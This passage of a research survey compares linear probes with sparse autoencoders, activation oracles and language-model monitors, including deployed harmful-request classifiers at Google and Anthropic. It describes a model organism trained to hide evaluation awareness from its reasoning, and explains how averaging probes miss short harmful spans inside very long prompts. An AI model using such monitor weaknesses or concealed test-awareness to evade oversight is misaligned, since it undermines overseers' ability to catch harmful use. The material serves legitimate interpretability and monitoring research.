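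Testing six extra methods also gives six more chances of a lucky score. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score from the baselines alone, then from the baselines and SAE probes together, and compared their test scores. An SAE probe that scored well in validation only by luck would have no advantage on the test data.

Their setup was slightly less strict. They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have favoured the baselines, and they chose the SAEs by average test score, which favoured the SAEs.

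With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit under these easy conditions, so they also tested four harder ones.

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
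| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe no better |
| Unfamiliar text | Eight tasks with altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Logistic regression usually better |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so choosing a method by its validation score would be close to arbitrary. The comparison there is therefore between two fixed methods.

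One of the altered tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE direction can fail. A single direction, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the direction was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French. The description was accurate for the English texts but too broad, and nobody could have learned this from the English test.

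Other researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a prompt instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, taking each direction's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Against baselines that used only the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines could use every token too. The researchers added one that learns two vectors, q to decide which tokens matter and v to read them:

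f = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q over all tokens t

Once this method was available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they looked for a strong baseline. Across eight SAE designs, the newer ones had slightly higher probing accuracy, but the trend was not statistically significant.

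### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on one practical task, recognising prompts that ask for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) and made some harmful requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and different innocent versions.

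A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on new prompts. A probe on a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 directions, SAE probes were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of this gap.

Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a probe with 20 inputs has less room to learn accidental patterns than one with thousands. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered the AUC by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the new prompts, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAE. The reconstruction had apparently lost information that matters much more on new prompts than on familiar ones. A better SAE might keep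 that information. But "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would be of limited help here.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could have beaten it by at most 0.001. This test could therefore show that SAEs are worse than the probe, but not that they are much better. It also covered only one concept in one model. Smith and colleagues didn't consider the result decisive, but it coincided with several other negative results, and the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

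### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Researchers can also use a direction to change what a model writes. They add it to the activations while the model is generating text, which is called steering:

h′ = h + αw

where h is the activation vector, w the direction and α the strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detection and steering. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, and 500 concepts per layer, which they took from published descriptions of SAE directions. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. The test passages included near misses, such as a related word used in another sense.

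For steering, a judge model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

One of the methods, the difference in means, involves hardly any fitting. It is the average activation vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction for both uses.

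| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE direction, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE direction, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
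| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |

The top three methods for detection are statistically tied. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept is clearly the best way to steer it. The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations are

h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

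where s is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of some unrelated property that varies at random. The best probe is (1, −1), because (1, −1) · h = s, with the unrelated property cancelled out. But (1, −1) equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so steering along it adds the concept and also suppresses the other property. The difference in means is (1, 0) on average, which is the concept's own direction. In this example the difference in means would also be the noisier detector, though, and on AxBench the two detected equally well. The effect can therefore explain only part of the gap.

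The two SAE rows differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the direction. When they used the 144 labelled examples instead of the published description, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. For detection, most of the problem was evidently in the descriptions, which a language model had written and which often focused on single words. Someone with labels can avoid this problem, but can also simply train a probe.

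Counting words, without looking inside the model, detected concepts with an AUC of 0.914, only 0.026 below the linear probe. A language model that has to include a concept in a passage tends to use telltale words, so these tests leave little room for activations to improve detection.

### A partial rebuttal on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better steering from the same kind of SAE. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For every pair of SAE direction and tag, they measured how well the direction's activity in a post predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as directions that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

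On several forums, steering with these directions scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, roughly 0.6 for the larger Gemma model. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random directions with their published descriptions, the scores were about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported. Prompting scored higher than steering in all of these tests.

Better names account for only part of the improvement. Even with the old descriptions, the directions that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones. They also tuned the steering strength for each topic on 15 instructions, whereas AxBench used five.

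However, Wu and colleagues chose a concept first and then looked for a way to steer towards it, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched the whole dictionary and kept the topics that some direction happened to match well. Their result shows that a good SAE contains some directions that steer effectively, but the SAE doesn't help a user who wants a topic outside those matches. The selected topics were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might have scored higher as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench and didn't run it on the new topics. They also didn't test difference in means or a linear probe on those topics, so the rebuttal doesn't settle how simple methods and SAEs rank when both get well-chosen concepts.

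### Autoencoders that are partly random

An SAE might score well on a test without having found the model's concepts, because some of its tens of thousands of directions will match almost any label by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked for this by comparing ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training they had restricted. In the first, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In the second, they let each direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, they fixed the weights that determine when each direction is active.

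| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small, but the best results mostly come from the version whose directions could move. That version can learn quite a lot, because a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. With completely fixed directions, the SAE reconstructed only 0.58 of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts. Learning therefore matters for both reconstruction and fact editing.

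In the probing test, at one setting, the SAE with completely fixed directions reached an accuracy of 0.70 with a single direction, the same as the fully trained SAE. The dictionaries had 73,728 directions, and the researchers picked the one that best separated the labelled examples. A good score for an SAE probe may therefore depend more on the labels and the size of the dictionary than on the concepts the SAE has learned.

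In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and nearly all of those were common ones. These three designs nevertheless reconstructed 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per input, recovered 43% of the directions. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. This agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that learning the right directions is the hard part. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the usual tests, not a final judgment on SAEs.

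### Finding problems that nobody had labelled

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues clean their data before the comparison on harmful requests. The harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, and one of the SAE directions that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this difference and others, such as brackets at the end of prompts. The linear probe went on to beat the SAE with a score of 0.999, but that score partly depends on the cleaning the SAE had made possible. Without it, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

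Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. An SAE direction that responded to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A linear probe could have revealed the same fault, since it was also most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. But they knew about the fault by then, and an SAE direction with a ready-made description is quicker to check than millions of tokens.

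They also looked at CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The output of an SAE direction that seemed to respond to bad grammar differed from many of the labels, and often those labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. Logistic regression found many of the same errors. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the SAE direction was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate on all sentences, so the SAE direction must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones.

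### Explaining activations in words

An activation oracle can answer questions that a probe isn't suited to. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study for this purpose. To insert an activation vector v, they add it to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

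h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracles' training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict nearby words.

One test of the oracles used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. A linear probe can only detect words that researchers have already thought of, because each candidate needs its own trained probe. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On all four auditing tasks, oracles at least matched the best earlier methods that use activations. On three of the tasks, they also at least matched the best method of any kind, including methods that only question the model.

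Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, argue that a nearest-neighbour search can do most of this without any training. They stored 26 million activation vectors from about 3,900 documents, each with the words around it. To explain a new vector a, a language model looks up its nearest neighbours, reads their texts and guesses what they have in common. It then averages the relevant neighbours to get a direction u of length 1, removes that direction,

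a′ = a − (u · a)u

and searches again with what remains, to find the next concept.

| Task | Balasubramanian and Feizi's method | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, near misses only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Finding the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding which gender a model assumes the user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

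The secret-word result is the best evidence for search. The method used a single lookup and came within seven points of the oracle. (The oracle's 80% isn't comparable with the earlier 21%. Balasubramanian and Feizi gave it the activations from a single token instead of the whole prompt, and also accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame".)

For the detection results, the language model wrote 25 pairs of sentences with and without the concept, and the method used the difference between their mean activations, with no search. The comparison covers only ten concepts, with two to eight near misses for each. The method also took the highest score at any token of a passage, while the oracle received an average over all tokens, which could hide a concept that appears only briefly. The results support a simple linear method over the oracle, but only when someone can name the concept.

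When listing the main concepts in a passage, the search method covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the other methods. It first did badly on summaries of American legislation because the stored documents included little legal text, so the researchers added some. Being able to fix a gap by adding documents is a practical advantage, but the researchers made no similar correction to the SAE or the oracle.

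A simple search can perform about as well as trained explainers on some tasks if a capable language model reads the results. Each explanation also takes more compute than a single pass through an SAE or an oracle, since the language model may search many times.

### A model with a known hidden state

Reliable labels don't exist for some properties, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Asking the model would change the prompt, and a prompt's presence in a benchmark doesn't prove that the model recognised it as a test.

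Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, solved this by training a model to reveal the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write a section sign in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep mentions of tests out of its reasoning. The sign seems to depend on what the model believes about its situation. When the researchers told the model that a conversation was not an evaluation, it wrote the sign less than 1% of the time.

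They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. Four of their ten linear probes were differences in means between prompts that described a test and prompts that described ordinary use. The other six learned from cases where the original Qwen model had mentioned a test in its reasoning. The researchers also tried an activation oracle and the Jacobian lens, a recent method from Anthropic that translates activations into words. The Jacobian is a table of how much each final activation changes when an earlier one changes slightly. With J as the average of this table over many texts, the lens computes

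word scores = U J h

where U is the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. Each word therefore gets roughly its own linear probe, whose weights come from the model instead of from labels. Donnelly and colleagues compared the scores of words about evaluation with those of words about deployment.

All the methods came from the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method just before the model began reasoning, which was generally the most informative point.

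| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of these methods is reliable enough to use. The BBH scores may even be inflated, because the BBH prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

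The lens's lead is less secure than it looks because its score is the best of 22 versions, compared with ten for the probe and 18 for the oracle. The researchers also picked each best version using the same results they report. Choosing versions on separate validation data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, would have prevented this. The conclusion that all three methods are unreliable is safer, since picking the best version can only inflate the scores.

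One of the differences in means was poor at detection but effective for steering, the opposite of the linear probe on AxBench. Its median AUC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet when the researchers steered the model with that direction on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of answers with the sign rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. Steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%.

The linear probes' poor results may be due to their training labels. The original model sometimes wrote that a question looked like a test question, and sometimes that a request seemed intended to test its behaviour. The sign was moderately correlated with the comments about test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not with those about intent (−0.09), and the best probe was trained on both combined. Fine-tuning may also have changed the activations enough to make probes trained on the original model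 less accurate. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately kept the sign out of the probes' training data, so their test doesn't show whether a probe trained on it would have worked, though models in ordinary use have no such sign on which to train a probe.

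## Linear probes in deployed monitoring

Companies can collect labelled examples of harmful requests, whereas nobody has reliable labels for whether a model recognises a test. Probes that detect harmful requests have moved from research into products. Google and Anthropic both use them to monitor what people ask their models to do, largely because a probe takes little compute to run.

### What a probe adds to the bill

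A linear probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so it needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a layer with 8,192 activations per token, that is about 16,000 operations per token. A separate monitor needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, about a million times as many.

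A linear probe takes little compute even when it reads every layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion. *The cognitive companion* (2026) used logistic regression to watch for an agent's reasoning going wrong and measured no added overhead.

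Linear probes also take little effort to train. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples are enough, and developers almost always have a language model write them. Each new model normally needs a new probe, but this may be changing. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of different models into a shared format. Logistic regressions trained once in that format did nearly as well on each model as probes trained specifically for that model.

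### Probes against language model monitors

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a monitor loses by using so little compute. Their probes read one layer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations, such as those involving medical advice, in which a model's answers or actions could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets.

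The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, about the same as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger models prompted to judge the conversations did better.

The probes look weaker at a threshold that allows few false alarms. With false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, then among 100,000 conversations the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and the language model would catch 55, each with 999 false alarms. Both are too inaccurate to block users on their own, but they could flag conversations for closer review.

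GPT-4o also labelled the test data, which may have favoured the probes. A trained probe can learn GPT-4o's criteria for high-stakes, while a prompted model has to rely on its own. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used to its training data improved it considerably, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70B model. The researchers didn't fine-tune the language model monitors on the same examples, so this comparison favours the probe.

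They also compared six ways of combining many tokens into one answer. A probe that learns which tokens matter, like the attention-based baseline of Kantamneni and colleagues, did only slightly better than a plain average. Using only the last token consistently gave poor results.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly when the important part of a prompt is short and the rest is long. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 150 tokens the average is 2.33, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens the average is −0.995, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

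In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by applying exponential smoothing, an old forecasting method, to the token scores, with equal weight on the latest score and the previous smoothed one. The probe's output is the highest smoothed score anywhere in the prompt. In the example, five consecutive harmful tokens raise the smoothed score from −1 to 3.84, however long the prompt is. On their tests, the averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which would add about 0.6% to the compute needed to run the main model. The smoothed probe's performance fell between that of classifiers that would add 2% and 9%.

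But taking the highest token score makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each token of a harmless prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, and the tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a million-token prompt does so 63% of the time.

### The probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The last column of the table is a weighted average over nine kinds of test data, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed harmful request.

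| Classifier | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, smoothed | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

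The selected probe is a compromise between an average and a maximum. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which then gives the token a value v and a weight a. Within every window of ten consecutive tokens it computes

window score = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

and it keeps the highest window score in the prompt. The standard version does this with ten separate sets of values and weights.

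Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.38%, but took 22 times the computing resources because the activations for such prompts don't all fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues also had a language model write and test about 2,500 probe designs. The best had an error of 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's error to call it better.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted Gemini classifiers and has comparable accuracy. Which has the lower error depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted. When Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as misses, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

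The linear probes in this table were probably poorly tuned. On public datasets, the same setup gave a linear probe a median AUC of 0.814, while the ordinary logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Their attention probe scored 0.975, so its lead over the linear probe shrinks by about four fifths when measured against the better baseline. Poor tuning can't explain the misses on long prompts, though, since the attention probe missed most of them too.

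### A cascade with two thresholds

A system can also send the cases a probe is unsure about to a language model. To illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the system uses two thresholds on the probe's score.

| Probe's score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 97,880 | 5 | lets them through |
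| In between | 2,000 | 40 | asks the language model |
| Above the upper threshold | 20 | 55 | flags them |

Suppose the language model catches 90% of the harmful requests it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then catches 36 harmful requests from the middle group and adds 20 false alarms.

| System | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Requests the language model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
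| Probe, upper threshold only | 55 | 20 | 0 |
| Probe, lower threshold only | 95 | 2,020 | 0 |
| Language model only | 90 | 999 | 100,000 |
| Cascade | 91 | 40 | 2,040 |

The cascade catches slightly more harmful requests than the language model alone, with far fewer false alarms and about a fiftieth of the compute. It does so well because the example assumes the language model's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score. If the language model is also error-prone on the requests the probe classifies poorly, and it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones in the middle group, the cascade raises 220 false alarms. Either way, the cascade misses the five harmful requests below the lower threshold, because it never passes them to the language model.

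In the Gemini tests, a cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues give two figures for the share of cases it passed to Flash, 8% and about 3%. The lower figure fits better with their estimate that the cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash. The margins of error mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

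McKenzie and colleagues found a smaller saving with a different rule. They sent the least certain cases to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and averaged its score with the probe's. Sending the model 40% of the cases worked as well as using it on all of them.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but those probes may differ from the one in the table.

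### Anthropic's probe also votes

The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe has one threshold on its probe. A linear probe reads all layers of the monitored model during every conversation. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too, and the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

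The probe never blocks anything alone, but its score has slightly more weight in the final decision than the language model classifier's (0.55 versus 0.45). If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is just on the harmless side of a threshold of 0. Including the probe's score in the final decision is useful because its mistakes overlap less with the classifier's than another language model's would.

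Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests, or roughly one in 110 of those forwarded. An earlier cascade with a small language model in place of the probe had flagged 0.036% of requests.

The new system cost about an eighth as much as that cascade and about a fortieth as much as having a language model read everything. Two changes account for the first saving. The small language model accounted for about 77% of the earlier cascade's cost, so replacing it with a probe that costs almost nothing leaves 23%. The new system also passes on 5.5% of the traffic instead of about 10%, which reduces the remaining cost to 0.23 × 0.55 = 0.13, or about an eighth of the original.

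Anthropic was still using this arrangement in September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that a probe screens all traffic for requests related to cyberattacks and hacking. In a second stage, the probe and a language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The description of these safeguards doesn't specify that the probe is linear, but a later passage says a sample of traffic came from "monitoring linear probes."

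### When is a modified probe still a linear probe?

BM25 with retuned constants is still BM25 because the formula stays the same, but some of these probes have changed much more. A linear probe should at least leave the monitored network unchanged and put everything it learns into one weighted sum of the activations. Any fixed rule can then combine the scores of different tokens. A good result from such a probe still shows that a single direction in the activations carries the property, which is why the linear form matters to interpretability researchers.

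| Monitor | Score for each token | How it combines tokens | Linear probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | weighted sum | average | yes |
| Anthropic's January 2026 probe | weighted sum over all layers | exponential smoothing | yes |
| McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe | weighted sum | average with learned weights | borderline |
| Selected Gemini probe | small neural network | learned weights, then the maximum | no |
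| Main model with a retrained last layer | retrained layer | inside the retrained layer | no |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the model's last layer and trained the copy to recognise harmful requests. The copy did nearly as well as retraining the whole model, but it computes new activations instead of reading the existing ones. A less obvious case is *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which adds an instruction after the user's text, asking the model to judge it, and then probes the activations that follow. It runs the instruction on a branch from the model's stored computation and discards the branch afterwards. The classifier can still be linear, but the model has to process a few tokens that it doesn't need for its answer.

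By this definition, linear probes have persisted at Anthropic until at least January 2026, and probably since. The evidence from Google supports the broader claim that small classifiers on existing activations persist.

The low cost comes from reusing the activations, and a nonlinear probe reuses them too. The selected Gemini probe costs almost the same as a linear one. Even an attention probe needs only two running numbers for each set of weights, the average so far, A, and the total weight so far, Z. When a token with value v and weight a arrives, the update is

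Z ← Z + a

A ← A + (a / Z)(v − A)

so the probe never has to go back over earlier tokens. Tools built on sparse autoencoders are becoming cheap as well. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, built classifiers from short logical rules about an average of 3.8 SAE directions. Running 1,000 of them at once left a model with 97 to 98% of its normal speed. Their average accuracy on 24 tasks was 80.5%, about 1.2 points below probes that used all 16,000 directions.

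Linear probes will need advantages besides using little compute if they are to last in their original form. One may be that they need less training data, since McKenzie and colleagues found that the plain averaging probe did best when examples were scarce. They may also be more accurate than the Gemini results suggest. Google's smoothed linear probe read one layer, and the researchers trained it on averages and added the smoothing only afterwards. Anthropic's reads every layer, and its training included smoothing and gave more weight to the tokens that looked most harmful. On Anthropic's tests, it caught harmful conversations almost as well as the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Neither company tested the other's design, so we don't know whether the small neural network in the Gemini probe would still give it an advantage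 over a linear probe trained in Anthropic's way.

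## Whether the record of other fields predicts the future of probes

Companies now use linear probes in their products, and newer interpretability tools have mostly failed to beat them at detecting concepts that somebody has named and labelled. The histories of other simple methods suggest an argument that this will continue:

1. Simple methods persisted in several fields.
2. They persisted for reasons that researchers have identified.
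3. Those reasons apply to linear probes too.
4. So linear probes will stay competitive as AI systems become more capable.

The first premise is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because people who make this argument tend to choose fields where a simple method survived.

### A forecaster in 2011

At the end of 2011, the same argument would have led to the wrong prediction that linear classifiers would keep winning in image classification. The leading systems passed hand-designed features to a linear classifier, and they had won the ImageNet contest two years running. Logistic regression had lasted in medicine, BM25 in search and exponential smoothing in forecasting. Hand's 2006 argument that simple classifiers capture most of what there is to predict also supported the prediction. Within a year, a deep network had won the contest with an error more than a third below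 the runner-up's.

The forecaster chose only fields where a simple method had survived, so the examples can't show how often simple methods survive. Suppose simple methods stay competitive for 20 years in either 10% or 50% of fields. If we picked four fields at random, we would be 625 times as likely to find that the simple method survived in all four under the 50% rate as under the 10% rate (0.5⁴ against 0.1⁴). But if we picked them because a simple method survived there, we would see four survivors under either rate. A fairer list in 2011 would have included speech recognition, where neural networks were just overtaking Gaussian mixtures.

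A defender of the analogy can reply that it doesn't need a survival rate. If we know why a simple method has lasted, we can check whether the same reason applies to the next case, and it makes sense to look for such reasons in the methods that have lasted. The forecaster could have made this check for ImageNet. Hand's argument applies when a simple rule is already close to the best possible accuracy, but the best ImageNet system of 2011 was wrong about five times as often as a trained person.

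What 2012 implies for probes also depends on what we call the simple method. Hand-designed features disappeared, but linear classifiers survived as the last layer of deep networks, and a linear probe resembles that layer more than it does the hand-designed features. People still choose by hand which layer and tokens the probe reads and how it combines the tokens' scores. If 2012 is a guide, those choices are the most likely to be replaced by learned ones, as some already have been in Google's probes for Gemini.

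### Reasons found after the fact

A different weakness of the second premise is that researchers proposed the reasons when they already knew which methods had lasted. A reason flexible enough to fit any outcome cannot support a forecast. For example, whether a probe wins or loses, someone can attribute the result to how well the network's features separated the classes.

In several fields, however, researchers tested a possible reason simple baselines persist by changing one thing and measuring the effect. Tian and colleagues retrained the network but kept the same kind of classifier, and accuracy rose. Musgrave and colleagues compared old and new training methods under equal conditions, and most of the reported gains disappeared. Meng and colleagues reworded an agent's queries, and BM25's lead over dense retrieval narrowed. The evidence for a noise ceiling in medicine is weaker, because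 small samples could also explain why different methods tie.

For probes, each of the four explanations leads to a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

| Why a simple method lasts | Forecast for linear probes | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier comparisons were unfair | Newer tools lose their leads once someone tunes the probe, whatever the model's size | Leads that survive tuning |
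| There is little more to predict | Complex classifiers only tie with probes, and a larger model doesn't help either | Error that keeps falling as models grow |
| It has learned little that new data could make wrong | The simplest probes do best on unfamiliar text | Complex probes that do better there |
| A network has already learned good features | Probes improve with the network and need fewer labels | Error that stays level or rises as models grow |

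The first forecast has done well in comparisons between probes and sparse autoencoders, but it is the same for small and large models. To learn about more capable systems, we need to know how probes change with model size.

### Probe accuracy and model size

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On many public datasets, a probe was already close to perfect after 32 examples, so they built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label. One pair consists of the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". Each dataset has up to a million labelled examples.

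Their measure of error is 1 − AUC. On the true and false statements, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the results closely follow

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22) = 0.86. Other families also follow a power law, but at very different rates.

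| Family | Models tested | Effect of doubling the size on error | Growth in size needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | × 0.76 | 6 times |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | × 0.79 | 8 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | × 0.86 | 24 times |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | × 0.89 | 62 times |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | × 0.93 | 750 times |

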